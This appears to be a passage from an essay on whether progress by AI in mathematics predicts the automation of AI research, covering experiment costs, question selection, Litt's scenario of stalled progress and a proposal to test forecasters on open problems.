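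Evidence from mathematics applies only partly to AI research. A computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take an expensive training run. Thousands of AI agents can work on a theorem at once, but they can't all use the largest data centre for their experiments. If waiting for such experiments slows AI research, forecasts based on progress in mathematics will put its automation too early.

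Somebody also has to decide what to work on. Open problems in mathematics come with precise statements that mathematicians have often spent decades refining, while AI researchers have to find their own questions. Braverman's essay is about choosing which mathematics is interesting and worth doing, a role he wants people to keep when proofs are easy to produce. Patel discussed a related difficulty with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. It can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough, and many real-world tasks don't fit the environments in which companies train AI. METR's November tests, in which AI designed evaluations that the staff found useless, also suggest that AI has trouble choosing what is worth doing.

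Solving problems faster may not make a field advance faster. In *The End of Mathematics*, prepared for a workshop at OpenAI, Litt (2026) imagined a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He wasn't predicting this, but he thought an explosion of mathematical output had clearly begun. AI companies could face a similar problem if their models produced more ideas than anyone could test.

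Patel's revision therefore depends on how much of AI research resembles proving theorems. If nearly all of it does, mathematics is a good preview, but if people still have to make judgements that nobody can check quickly, those judgements will limit the speed of the whole. The 2026 results are strong evidence about the part that resembles mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how large the rest is.

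Mathematics could also test forecasters' judgement more directly. Specialists could take a fixed list of open problems and record the probability that each will be proved by several dates, along with an estimate of how many new ideas it needs. Within a few years, there might be enough proofs to show whether people who thought a problem was close were usually right, and whether counting missing ideas predicted anything. Hanson's experts and Lifland's team made the same kind of estimate about AI, which no backtest of computing power can check. A good record in mathematics wouldn't prove that anyone can judge the distance to AGI, but a bad one would be a strong reason to distrust estimates for AGI, which lacks the exact definition that these problems have.
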